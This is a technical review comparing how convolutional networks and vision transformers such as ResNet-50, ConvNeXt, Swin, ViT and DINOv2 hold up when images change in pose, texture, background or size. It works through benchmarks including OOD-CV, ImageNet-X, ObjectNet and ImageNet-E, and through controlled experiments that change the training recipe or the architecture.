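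Whether DINOv2 or Swin scores higher also depends on how researchers run the test. In the original PUG-ImageNet results, DINOv2 averaged 34.4% over the ten factors and Swin-B averaged 42.4%. In Leinberger's tests on the same dataset, DINOv2-B scored 46.1% and the much larger Swin-L scored 44.5%. The two studies may have used different image sizes, and they probably turned DINOv2's features into labels in different ways.

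Among the supervised networks, Swin-L does better than ViT-L, just as Swin-B did better than ViT-B in the original PUG-ImageNet results. Hiera-L, another transformer that works in stages, scores 25.0%. Swin-L's lead on rendered objects may partly reflect better training, because it also classifies ordinary photographs better. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, Swin-L scores 74.2% and ViT-L scores 66.4%.

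The thesis tests only one convolutional network, ResNet-50, so its results don't support Leinberger's general conclusion that convolutional networks are highly vulnerable to spatial and textural changes. ConvNeXt, also a convolutional network, did much better than ResNet-50 on edited photographs and might have done so here too.

One of the thesis's conclusions about texture also looks doubtful. In a second dataset, Leinberger replaced the original materials with plain coloured plastic, and DINOv2-L's accuracy fell from 48.1% to about 31%. Leinberger attributes the fall to the loss of texture. But the 31% is an average over five viewpoints, including difficult ones from behind and above, whereas the images with original materials seem to show objects only from the front. DINOv2-L scores 45.2% on plastic objects seen from the front. From the same viewpoint, ResNet-50 scores 25.6% with original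 materials and 24.8% with plastic. Removing the texture therefore seems to have reduced each network's accuracy only slightly.

The next table gives accuracy under individual conditions in the main dataset, using nearest neighbours for DINOv2-L and ResNet-50's own classifier.

| Condition | DINOv2-L (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Front view, original material, plain background | 43.8 | 18.8 |
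| View from above | 18.1 | 1.9 |
| Glass | 22.5 | 3.1 |
| Camouflage pattern | 34.4 | 3.1 |
| Living room | 38.8 | 7.5 |
| Red light | 45.0 | 10.0 |

A drop in percentage points can be misleading when the starting accuracy is low. When objects are seen from above, DINOv2-L loses 25.7 points and ResNet-50 loses 16.9, but ResNet-50 starts at only 18.8%, so it keeps 10% of its accuracy while DINOv2-L keeps 41%. With glass objects, DINOv2-L again loses more points but keeps a larger share of its accuracy. The results for camouflage, the living room and red light are easier to interpret because ResNet-50 loses more by both measures.

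## Tests on real photographs sorted by attribute

Unedited photographs avoid both the artefacts of editing software and the unfamiliar look of rendered objects. But if a bus is photographed in fog, there is rarely a second photograph of it in the same street on a clear day, so researchers have to compare one set of photographs with another. The two sets show different objects and usually differ in several attributes at once. Researchers also can't calculate conserved correct predictions (PCCP), a measure that needs the same scene before and after a change.

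### How OOD-CV isolates one attribute

In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to find photographs that differ from the training images in only one attribute. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. They chose ten kinds of rigid object, such as cars, chairs and trains, from PASCAL3D+, a dataset that records each object's three-dimensional pose. They then searched the internet for odd combinations such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". They sorted the results by shape, texture, context (the object's surroundings) and weather, and discarded photographs that were unusual in more than one way.

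For pose and shape, they also split PASCAL3D+ itself so that the training images included none of the test poses or shapes. Three annotators removed any training images that looked too much like the test photographs. For each of the 2,632 new photographs, an annotator drew a box around the object and aligned a 3D model with it to record its pose, and at least two others checked the result. Each photograph took about 15 minutes.

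In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) increased the number of new photographs to 7,983, partly by searching in Chinese. They also added occlusion by pasting people, animals and plants to cover 40 to 60% of the object, so this part of the benchmark uses edited images.

The table gives ResNet-50's classification accuracy in both versions. The network saw only the part of each photograph inside the object's box.

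| Test photographs | OOD-CV (%) | OOD-CV-v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Unusual shape | 73.2 | 68.7 |
| Unusual pose | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| Unusual texture | 76.2 | 67.6 |
| Unusual context | 78.7 | 65.1 |
| Unusual weather | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Occlusion | – | 58.5 |

Context caused the smallest drop in the first version (6.5 points), but in the second its drop (18.8 points) was the largest apart from occlusion's. Weather went from the largest drop to the second smallest. The results for an attribute therefore depend heavily on which photographs the researchers happened to find, and a ranking of networks on one collection may not hold on another.

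Imperfect sorting could also have a large effect on the results, because two unusual attributes together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the first version, an unusual pose alone lowered accuracy by 11.4 points and an unusual context alone by 6.5, but the two together lowered it by 24.5. If some of the "context" photographs also show slightly unusual poses, the drop attributed to context will be too large.

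### Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-T

To compare the two families, Zhao and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with Swin-T, which has a similar number of parameters, and kept the other settings the same. They tested classification, object detection (finding and labelling each object in a scene) and pose estimation (working out which way an object faces), running each experiment five times. Swin-T was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs, but both networks lost the same amount of accuracy on unusual ones, within the margin of error. They concluded that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks.

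The shared settings may have favoured ResNet-50, though. Zhao and colleagues trained the classifiers in the second version with batches of 256 images, a learning rate that started at 0.03 and fell in steps, and 90 passes through the training data. These are close to the usual settings for a ResNet, and Pinto and colleagues warn that such settings can limit a transformer's performance. Both classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably reduces the problem, but Swin-T might still have done better with its own settings.

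The first version also couldn't have detected a small difference. Its error margins for classification are about 2 points. If these are standard deviations over five runs, the averages for two networks would have to differ by about 3 points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. On ImageNet-E's edited photographs, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B differed by only 1.7 points on average, a gap that would probably have gone undetected here.

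In the second version, ResNet-50's error margins shrink to between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so a gap of about half a point should stand out from the variation between runs. Most attributes have between 1,300 and 2,300 photographs, so the choice of photographs still adds a couple of points of uncertainty. It is also unclear how much of the comparison is new. Zhao and colleagues say they reran all the experiments, but the results and error margins for their main pose-estimation network on the original five attributes are identical in both papers, as is the sentence about the margin of error.

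Results in *NOVUM*, which has some of the same authors, look very different. The table gives accuracy on OOD-CV for the four networks from *NOVUM*'s occlusion test. These networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-B | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 45.1 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| Pose | 61.2 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 71.4 |
| Shape | 55.2 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 65.9 |
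| Texture | 48.3 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 61.4 |
| Weather | 47.3 | 47.1 | 54.5 | 59.6 |
| Average | 51.4 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 64.2 |

Swin-T beats ResNet-50 by 12.8 points on average and by at least 10 on every attribute. It also beats ConvNeXt by 8.2 points, although ConvNeXt usually lost less accuracy than Swin on edited photographs. Swin-T also did worse than both ConvNeXt and ViT-B when *NOVUM* covered parts of the objects.

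The conflict between the two studies probably comes from how they trained the networks or prepared the images. ResNet-50 averaged 74.2% over the five attributes in the first OOD-CV paper and 51.4% in *NOVUM*. This gap of almost 23 points for the same architecture is much larger than Swin-T's lead. The shared training recipe in OOD-CV may have suited ResNet-50 and hidden an advantage for Swin-T, or *NOVUM*'s training may have suited ResNet-50 badly. Training each network on the same images with several recipes would help settle the question.

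### ImageNet-X and its error ratio

Sorting existing test photographs takes less work than collecting new ones and lets researchers compare far more networks. For *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had people label all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. An annotator saw each photograph beside three typical examples of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed. These factors include pose, background, colour, texture, lighting, size, and whether a person or another object blocks the view. The typical examples were the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. This seems unlikely to favour ResNet-50 much, since 115 networks more accurate than ResNet-50 classified an average of 99.4% of these examples correctly.

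Annotators could choose several factors, and they marked pose and background for most photographs. Idrissi and colleagues therefore picked one main factor for each photograph by using a language model to compare the annotator's written explanation with the factors chosen. They measured a network's weakness on a factor by its error ratio:

E = (1 − accuracy on photographs with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all photographs)

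A ratio of 1 means that the network makes mistakes at its usual rate. For example, a ViT with 84% accuracy is wrong on 16% of all photographs. Its ratio for texture is about 2.1, so it is wrong on about 34% of the photographs whose main difference is an unusual texture.

The error ratio can make a better network look worse. Suppose one network scores 70% overall and 50% on unusual textures, and another scores 85% and 70%. The second network is more accurate on unusual textures and loses fewer points (15 against 20), but its error ratio is higher (2.0 against 1.7). The ratio is most useful for comparing networks with similar overall accuracy.

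The ratio also doesn't directly measure sensitivity to an attribute. When Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with different augmentations, the ratio for pose was roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so photographs that differed mainly in pose were easier than average. Yet pose was the hardest change in the rendered scenes of Ibrahim and colleagues. The likely explanation is that most ImageNet photographs show objects in fairly ordinary poses, so a photograph that differs from the typical examples only in pose is still easy to classify.

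### Similar weaknesses in both families

Idrissi and colleagues studied 2,200 models and found that they mostly share the same weaknesses. They looked more closely at 209 of these models, mostly convolutional networks with only a few vision transformers, and found that overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well. Texture, subcategory (such as an unusual breed of dog) and objects blocking the view were among the hardest factors. Some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the dataset, because ImageNet's labels are also less reliable for the factors on which networks do poorly.

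ResNet-50's error ratio for texture was about 2.5, compared with 2.1 for a ViT. The ViT also did relatively better on style and on photographs with several objects. When Idrissi and colleagues compared three sizes of each architecture, the ViTs' main advantages were on partly visible objects, dark photographs and photographs with several objects. They suggest that ViTs cope better with several objects because, unlike ResNets, they don't average features over the whole image at the end.

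These differences are weak evidence about architecture, because the ViT was trained on the larger ImageNet-21k and some groups of photographs are very small. The presence of several objects is the main difference in only 41 photographs, and style in only 44. For a network with 84% accuracy, one more mistake among the 41 would raise the error ratio by 0.15.

Vishniakov and colleagues compared matched networks, which reduces the problem of unequal training data. With supervised training, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B had similar error ratios on every factor except style and people blocking the view. With CLIP training, they differed only on style and photographs with several objects, where ConvNeXt had the higher ratio, and on dark photographs, where ViT did. Texture had the highest ratio for all four networks. The next table gives the average ratio for each size.

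| Size | ConvNeXt, supervised | ViT, supervised | ConvNeXt, CLIP | ViT, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.50 | 1.46 | – | – |
| Base | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Large | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Huge | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

Neither family is consistently ahead, and the largest gap between a ConvNeXt and the ViT beside it is 0.07. CLIP networks have ratios about 0.2 lower than supervised networks of the same size. Vishniakov and colleagues consider this an advantage for CLIP and attribute it to more diverse training data, but they note that the ratio is relative to overall accuracy. The CLIP networks make more errors in absolute terms. The base CLIP ViT is wrong on 33% of all photographs, so its ratio of 1.19 implies an error rate of about 39% on photographs with a given factor, averaged over the factors. The same calculation gives 21% for the supervised ViT.

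The two families also had similar weaknesses on generated images. In *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025), ConvNeXt-B scored 59.2 overall and a CLIP ViT-B scored 57.6, and their scores were very close on six of ten attributes. A CLIP version of ConvNeXt-B differed more from the ordinary ConvNeXt-B on some attributes. It scored much lower on rotation (47.0 against 77.5) but slightly higher on style (45.1 against 41.3). Training can therefore change which attributes a network handles poorly, without a change in architecture.

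A difference between two networks on a single factor could also easily come from their augmentation. Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 many times, varying only the strength of one kind of augmentation at a time. Random colour changes made the network better at unusual colours and dark photographs but worse at unusual poses. Blurring improved its results on texture but also hurt them on pose. Stronger cropping helped with pose and partly visible objects but made small objects harder to recognise.

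### Adding noise to the object or the background

A network's accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds doesn't show how much it normally relies on the background. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured this reliance more directly with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, with an outline of each object. They combined the classes into ten broader ones, such as dog, ship and truck. They then added random noise to either the object or the background and compared how much each lowered accuracy.

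With linear probing, all the networks scored above 90% on clean photographs. Moayeri and colleagues then applied seven levels of noise to about 5,000 test photographs, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the usual 0–255 scale of pixel values. They repeated each test ten times, which makes about 350,000 trials per network for each region. Their measure is relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

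RFS = (a_b − a_o) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_b is accuracy with noise in the background, a_o is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so RFS ranges from −1 to 1. A high value means noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise in the background. For example, if a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70% and RFS is 0.2 / (2 × 0.3), or about 0.33.

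At low noise levels, the transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than the ResNets, but their RFS rose as the noise increased, while the ResNets' stayed mostly the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention towards the object when an image is badly corrupted. In another test, they replaced the background with plain grey and trained a new linear layer on the result. Accuracy stayed high only with the transformers' features, which suggests that changes to the background disturb their representation of the object less.

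The measure may account for some of the difference at high noise levels. Its denominator is calculated as if accuracy could fall to zero, but guessing among ten classes gives about 10%. This limits the RFS of a network that noise has reduced almost to guessing, and ResNets were generally less robust to noise than transformers. The result with grey backgrounds doesn't have this problem, so it is probably the stronger evidence.

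The transformers also differed from one another, so attention is an incomplete explanation. DeiTs had a much lower RFS than ViTs trained on ImageNet-21k, possibly because DeiTs were trained with heavier augmentation. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 32 pixels also lowered RFS. The type of object mattered across all the architectures. For birds and ships, noise in the background often hurt recognition more than noise on the object itself. The study didn't test Swin or ConvNeXt, so it can't show whether a modern convolutional network would behave like the ResNets.

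### ObjectNet and newer networks

Barbu and colleagues created ObjectNet in 2019 by asking people to photograph household objects at home, often rotated, from unusual angles or in unexpected rooms. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 photographs in those classes. Barbu and colleagues reported that leading networks did about 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

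In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that the original ObjectNet tests used whole cluttered scenes instead of the labelled object alone. A network might name another object in the scene and be marked wrong. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), summarizing Borji's work, notes that accuracy drops much less when networks classify the object in isolation. Much of the original drop therefore came from what surrounded the objects, but cropping removes both the background and competing objects, so it can't separate their effects.

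Researchers still test newer networks on ObjectNet, usually reporting one score for all its photographs. The next table gives linear-probing results from *DINOv3* (2025). All the networks are vision transformers, and each received 1,024 patches per image.

| Network | Size | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | g | 84.8 | 54.5 |
| DINOv2 | g | 87.3 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion parameters | 85.9 | 69.7 |
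| SigLIP 2 | g | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion parameters | 88.4 | 79.0 |
| PEcore | G | 89.3 | 80.2 |

DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by only 1.1 points on ImageNet but by 12.6 on ObjectNet. Its greater size can't fully explain this, since Web-DINO has the same number of parameters and scores 9.3 points lower than DINOv3. Training data and method can therefore greatly affect a transformer's accuracy on difficult photographs, even when ImageNet accuracy hardly changes. But the ObjectNet score doesn't show whether DINOv3 improved more on backgrounds, viewpoints or rotations.

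Transformers also differ widely on more specific tests of geometry. *PoseBench* (2026) used a ranking score to measure how well networks' features capture an object's pose. The score fell by 21% for DINOv2, 32% for supervised ViTs and 40% for DeiT III when real images replaced clean template images. DINOv2 also lost the least when less of the object was visible. DINOv3's score fell by 24%, so its lead on ObjectNet doesn't carry over to this task. A network that ignores pose could still classify objects well, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor classification.

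*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well networks segment objects as the viewpoint moves further from the reference view. DINOv3 had the highest score throughout. TIPS, another plain ViT, lost more than 0.2 in mIoU between 15° and 75°.

These tests of pose and viewpoint provide little evidence about convolution, but *Beyond Resolution* (2026) tested both families on changes in object size. It measured how well twelve networks, including ResNet-50, two ConvNeXt V2s, Swin-L and DINOv3, could use one photograph of an object to find others of it. All twelve did worse when the object filled a different share of the frame in the photograph to be found than in the one they were given, even Swin-L, whose staged design should help it handle changes in scale.

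## Experiments that change the architecture or the training recipe alone

Most of the networks compared so far differ from each other in several ways at once. Changing one part of a network, or one part of its training, and then repeating the test is a more direct way to find a cause. However, the best-known experiments of this kind mostly didn't measure changes to single attributes. They used five sets of images that differ from ImageNet in more general ways:

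- ImageNet-A has real photographs that are hard to classify, for instance because of fog or occlusion.
- ImageNet-C has photographs with digital corruptions such as noise and blur. Its score is an error, so lower is better.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet's objects.
- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.
- Stylized-ImageNet has photographs in which software has replaced the local textures but kept the overall shapes.

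Stylized-ImageNet comes closest to changing only one attribute, texture. A gain on the other four datasets could have many causes, and none of the five measures how well a network performs when the same object turns or shrinks.

### One recipe for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a plain ViT of similar size. They trained both on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs, and both reached about 77% accuracy. They then changed ResNet-50's training recipe step by step to make it more like DeiT-S's.

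| Network and recipe | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.4 | 3.3 | 56.9 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, smoother schedule and DeiT-S's optimiser | 76.4 | 3.1 | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's whole recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, smoother schedule, RandAug and Mixup | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
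| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Augmentation made the most difference. RandAug applies random distortions to the training images, and Mixup blends pairs of them. DeiT-S's optimiser made ResNet-50 slightly worse. This is one reason ResNet-50 does better with selected parts of DeiT-S's training recipe than with all of it.

Bai and colleagues concluded that the key to the gap is the "self-attention-like" architecture rather than the training recipe. I think their numbers support a weaker conclusion.

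ResNet-50's best training recipe removed between a third and a little over half of DeiT-S's lead: 3.1 of 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, 5.6 of 9.9 on ImageNet-C and 2.5 of 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet. ImageNet-A also puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

After 300 epochs of training, the usual length for DeiT-S, the ResNet closest to it in accuracy was ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters. DeiT-S led ResNet-101 by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 3.0 on ImageNet-C, compared with 5.9 and 4.3 over the best ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs. On Stylized-ImageNet, its lead grew from 2.2 points to 3.2.

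In another test, changing the training recipe reversed which of the two networks scored higher. An attacker pasted four textured patches, chosen to cause mistakes, over up to a tenth of each image. ResNet-50 scored 19.7% and DeiT-S scored 47.7%, but only DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix and RandAug, it scored 52.4%. The same combination lowered its score on Stylized-ImageNet to 7.1%, so a recipe that helps with one kind of change can hurt with another.

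Bai and colleagues also built a hybrid by feeding the output of a small ResNet into a small DeiT. With the same training recipe and a similar size, the hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-S. They took this as further evidence that attention improves robustness. But the hybrid added whole transformer blocks, which contain more than attention, so the comparison can't separate the effect of attention from that of the other parts.

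### ResNets with the other parts of a transformer

Two of the four researchers on that study later helped to test those parts separately. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, trained convolutional networks with DeiT-S's 300-epoch recipe and kept the computation close to DeiT-S's. They made four changes to the ResNet:

1. They replaced its blocks with wider ones that use depthwise convolution. They tried four arrangements, including one that puts the depthwise filter first, as ConvNeXt does.
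2. They cut the image into 16×16-pixel patches at the input, like a plain ViT.
3. They enlarged the filters from 3×3 to as much as 11×11, so that each layer reaches further across the image.
4. They kept only one of the three activation functions and one of the three normalisation layers in each block.

The next table follows the ConvNeXt-style arrangement, which had the best final scores on the four tests of robustness.

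| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| New blocks only | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| New blocks, patches | 77.9 | 17.0 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
| New blocks, fewer layers | 80.5 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
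| New blocks, fewer layers, large filters | 81.4 | 15.8 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 33.8 |
| All four changes | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

With the new blocks alone, the convolutional network beat DeiT-S on renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches. Splitting the input image into patches helped most on Stylized-ImageNet, by about 4 points, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2. Using fewer activation and normalisation layers helped most on ImageNet-R. Larger filters brought smaller gains on every test. With all four changes, the convolutional network beat DeiT-S on all four robustness tests, and the results varied little when Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds.

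The patch step combines two changes. Besides dividing the image into patches, Wang and colleagues removed two of the later downsampling steps to keep the final grid at 7×7, so most of the network works on a single coarse grid, as a plain ViT does. When they replaced the patches with four small overlapping convolutions, the network scored 16.2 to 16.9% on Stylized-ImageNet across the four arrangements, almost as much as with patches (16.2 to 17.4%), but gained much less on ImageNet-C. The coarse grid may therefore explain most of the gain on Stylized-ImageNet, while the patches themselves help with corruptions.

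DeiT-S kept its lead on one test, ImageNet-A. At the usual image size, it scored 19.9% and the four redesigned ResNets scored 11.8 to 14.0%. The gap narrowed with larger images, on which DeiT-S scored 23.6% and the ResNets scored 19.0 to 22.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small. If so, the redesigned ResNets have a weakness with small objects that ConvNeXt doesn't seem to share, since ConvNeXt-B lost less accuracy than ViT-B when the objects in ImageNet-E were made smaller.

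Attention also does not easily explain their scores for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. ConvNeXt-T did better than Swin-T on all four robustness tests, including ImageNet-R (47.2% against 41.3%) and ImageNet-C (an error of 41.6 against 48.4). Swin-T had higher ImageNet accuracy than DeiT-S but a clearly worse score on ImageNet-C, although both use attention.

### Each family with its own recipe

Pinto and colleagues pretrained every network on ImageNet-21k but kept a separate training recipe for each family. Two of their tests are closer to attribute changes than the five general test sets. The first replaces an object's background with one from an image of the same class or a different class, and the difference in accuracy between the two shows how much the network relies on the background. The second gives an object the texture of another class and measures how often the network still predicts the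 object's class.

| Network | Background gap (points) | Correct despite the wrong texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 (ResNet) | 7.0 | 31.1 |
| BiT-R50x3 (ResNet, three times as wide) | 4.9 | 33.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Swin-B | 4.5 | 27.0 |
| ViT-B | 4.3 | 30.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 3.6 | 35.2 |
| Swin-L | 4.5 | 30.1 |
| ViT-L | 4.0 | 47.2 |

ConvNeXt relied on backgrounds slightly less than either kind of transformer. Widening the ResNet removed most of the gap between it and the transformers, so part of the apparent effect of attention in comparisons with small ResNets may be an effect of size. ViT-L was far ahead on textures, but attention alone doesn't explain its lead, because ViT-B was level with ConvNeXt-B and both Swins were behind the matching ConvNeXts.

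A third test joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to give the right answer. After fine-tuning, all the networks relied on the digit, the simpler half. Accuracy fell to between 48 and 53%, about the level of guessing, when Pinto and colleagues randomised the digits, but stayed above 95% when they randomised the photographs. They found neither family clearly better.

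Two later comparisons don't control the recipe either. Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, describe a unified training setup for 58 networks but used ready-made weights for most of them. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested recognition of objects broken into fragments and, to compare the two architectures, included only networks trained on ImageNet-1k. Convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and ViTs 31.2%, and the difference was not significant.

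### Retraining ResNet-50 for ImageNet-E

Better results on general tests don't always carry over to attribute changes. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images to reduce its reliance on texture. It had a lower error on ImageNet-C than an ordinary ResNet-50 (69.3 against 76.7), but a larger average drop in accuracy on ImageNet-E. It did especially badly on small objects, perhaps because texture is useful when the shape is hard to make out.

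They tested seven retrained ResNet-50s in all. Every row of the next table except the last has the same architecture. The averages are over ImageNet-E's four background edits and its six edits to size, position and rotation.

| Network and training | Unedited accuracy (%) | Background drop | Geometry drop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 92.7 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| ResNet-50, improved recipe | 94.6 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
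| ResNet-50, images with conflicting shape and texture | 93.3 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix (mixed augmentations) | 93.5 | 14.5 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment (images altered by other networks) | 92.9 | 16.2 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| ResNet-50, added noise | 91.9 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 91.6 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial images | 82.0 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
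| ViT-S | 94.1 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 13.2 |

The improved training recipe from Wightman and colleagues reduced the average drop by 3.9 points without changing the architecture. Switching to ViT-S, which changes both the architecture and the recipe, and possibly the pretraining data, reduced it by only 2.6 points.

Switching to ViT-S helped mainly with geometry edits, where it did as well overall as the retrained ResNet-50. It lost less than the retrained ResNet-50 on rotation (17.1 points against 19.6) and on enlarged objects. On background edits, the retrained ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points, or by 1.7 points without the adversarial backgrounds, which may favour some architectures.

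Li and colleagues also credit attention for the results of ResNeSt-50, a ResNet variant that learns how much weight to give each channel. Its average drop was 12.6 points, 3.1 fewer than the ordinary ResNet-50's. But the retrained ResNet-50 did even better without this mechanism, and Li and colleagues don't match the models' training recipes, so the gain isn't good evidence that attention over channels helps.

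A more targeted experiment replaced the backgrounds of some of ResNet-50's training images at random. Only 8,781 training images had the object outlines needed for this. Accuracy rose from 77.5 to 79.0% on ImageNet and from 83.7 to 85.0% on ImageNet-E. The gain was no larger on edited photographs than on ordinary ones, so it isn't clear that the network became less sensitive to attribute changes.

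### Adding a transformer to a ResNet

Li and colleagues tested a hybrid on ImageNet-E that follows the design of Bai and colleagues. They fed the output of the third block of R50d, a revised ResNet-50, into ViT-S. They report a gain of 1.04 points over the original ResNet-50, but their figures show that the gain is over R50d, whose average drop was already 4.7 points smaller than the ordinary ResNet-50's.

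| Accuracy drop (points) | R50d | ViT-S | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four background edits, average | 9.7 | 16.1 | 10.9 |
| Four size edits, average | 7.8 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Small object, random position | 20.5 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| Random rotation | 19.3 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| All ten edits, average | 11.0 | 14.6 | 10.0 |

The ViT-S in the main results, which lost 13.2 points, is a different model from this one. The hybrid did better than R50d on all six geometry edits and worse on all four background edits. Its advantage is clearest on rotation, where transformers also did relatively well in the main results.

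Attention alone can't explain the hybrid's advantage, because ViT-S lost more accuracy than R50d on every edit except rotation and enlarged objects. Convolutional early layers followed by attention may work better than either convolution or attention alone. The hybrid may also be a stronger network overall, since its accuracy before the edits was 95.4%, compared with 93.8% for R50d. Li and colleagues don't report the hybrid's size or compare it with a convolutional network of equal size, which would be the obvious control.

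### One ViT-B with different pretraining

Changing only the training affects a plain ViT's results at least as much. ViT-B lost 11.05 points on average with ordinary supervised training, but 9.05 when it was pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE) and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The average drop was 9.82 points with SimMIM, which also learns by filling in missing patches, and 10.35 with MoCo v3, which learns to match different views of the same image.

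Li and colleagues give ViT-B's baseline average drop as 10.62 in their text but 11.05 in their tables, and they don't explain the difference. The ten individual drops average 11.05, so the gain from MAE is better put at 2.0 points than at 1.6. The architecture stays the same, but the training objective changes, and the fine-tuning recipe and pretraining data may change too. The 2.0 points therefore measure the combined effect of all the training differences.

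With that package, the plain ViT loses about as many points as Swin-B, which lost 8.99. Swin's lead over the supervised ViT-B therefore need not come from its windows or its shrinking grid. ConvNeXt-B lost fewer points than either, at 7.26. MAE also reduced ViT-B's drop on all four background edits, although the MAE tested by Ibrahim and colleagues was very sensitive to backgrounds. They had fine-tuned that model on rendered objects in one usual setting, whereas ImageNet shows each class against many backgrounds.

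Pretraining can also make the drop larger. A ViT-B pretrained with CLIP and then trained on ImageNet lost about 18 points. The best and worst ViT-B models therefore differ by about 9 points, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B do.

The effect of training can also depend on a network's size. "Noisy student" training, in which a network learns from another network's predictions for unlabelled images, barely changed the average drop of the small convolutional network EfficientNet-B0 (16.12 to 16.07), but reduced the average drop of the much larger EfficientNet-B7 from 10.16 to 8.06.

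### Distillation between the families

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If robustness depended only on what a network learns to output, a ResNet student should be able to acquire it from a transformer teacher.

Bai and colleagues found little sign that distillation transfers robustness from teacher to student. ResNet-50 scored 4.5% on ImageNet-A and 8.2% on Stylized-ImageNet without a teacher, and 5.2% and 9.8% with the same recipe and DeiT-S as its teacher. DeiT-S itself had scored 12.2% and 13.0%. When ResNet-50 was the teacher, DeiT-S kept most of its advantage, scoring 10.9% and 11.9%. The researchers concluded that the advantage comes from the architecture.

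Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with their redesigned ResNets, which then beat their teacher, DeiT-S, on all four robustness tests. But these networks had already beaten DeiT-S on all four without distillation, which changed most of their scores by less than a point. Both studies suggest that the student's design matters more than the teacher's in this setting, but the important part of that design need not be attention.

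*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) measured shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture indicate different classes. A ResNet-18 became more shape-biased when its teacher was a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, but hardly changed when its teacher was a ViT. The teachers differed in training as well as architecture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of distilling from a transformer into a convolutional network.

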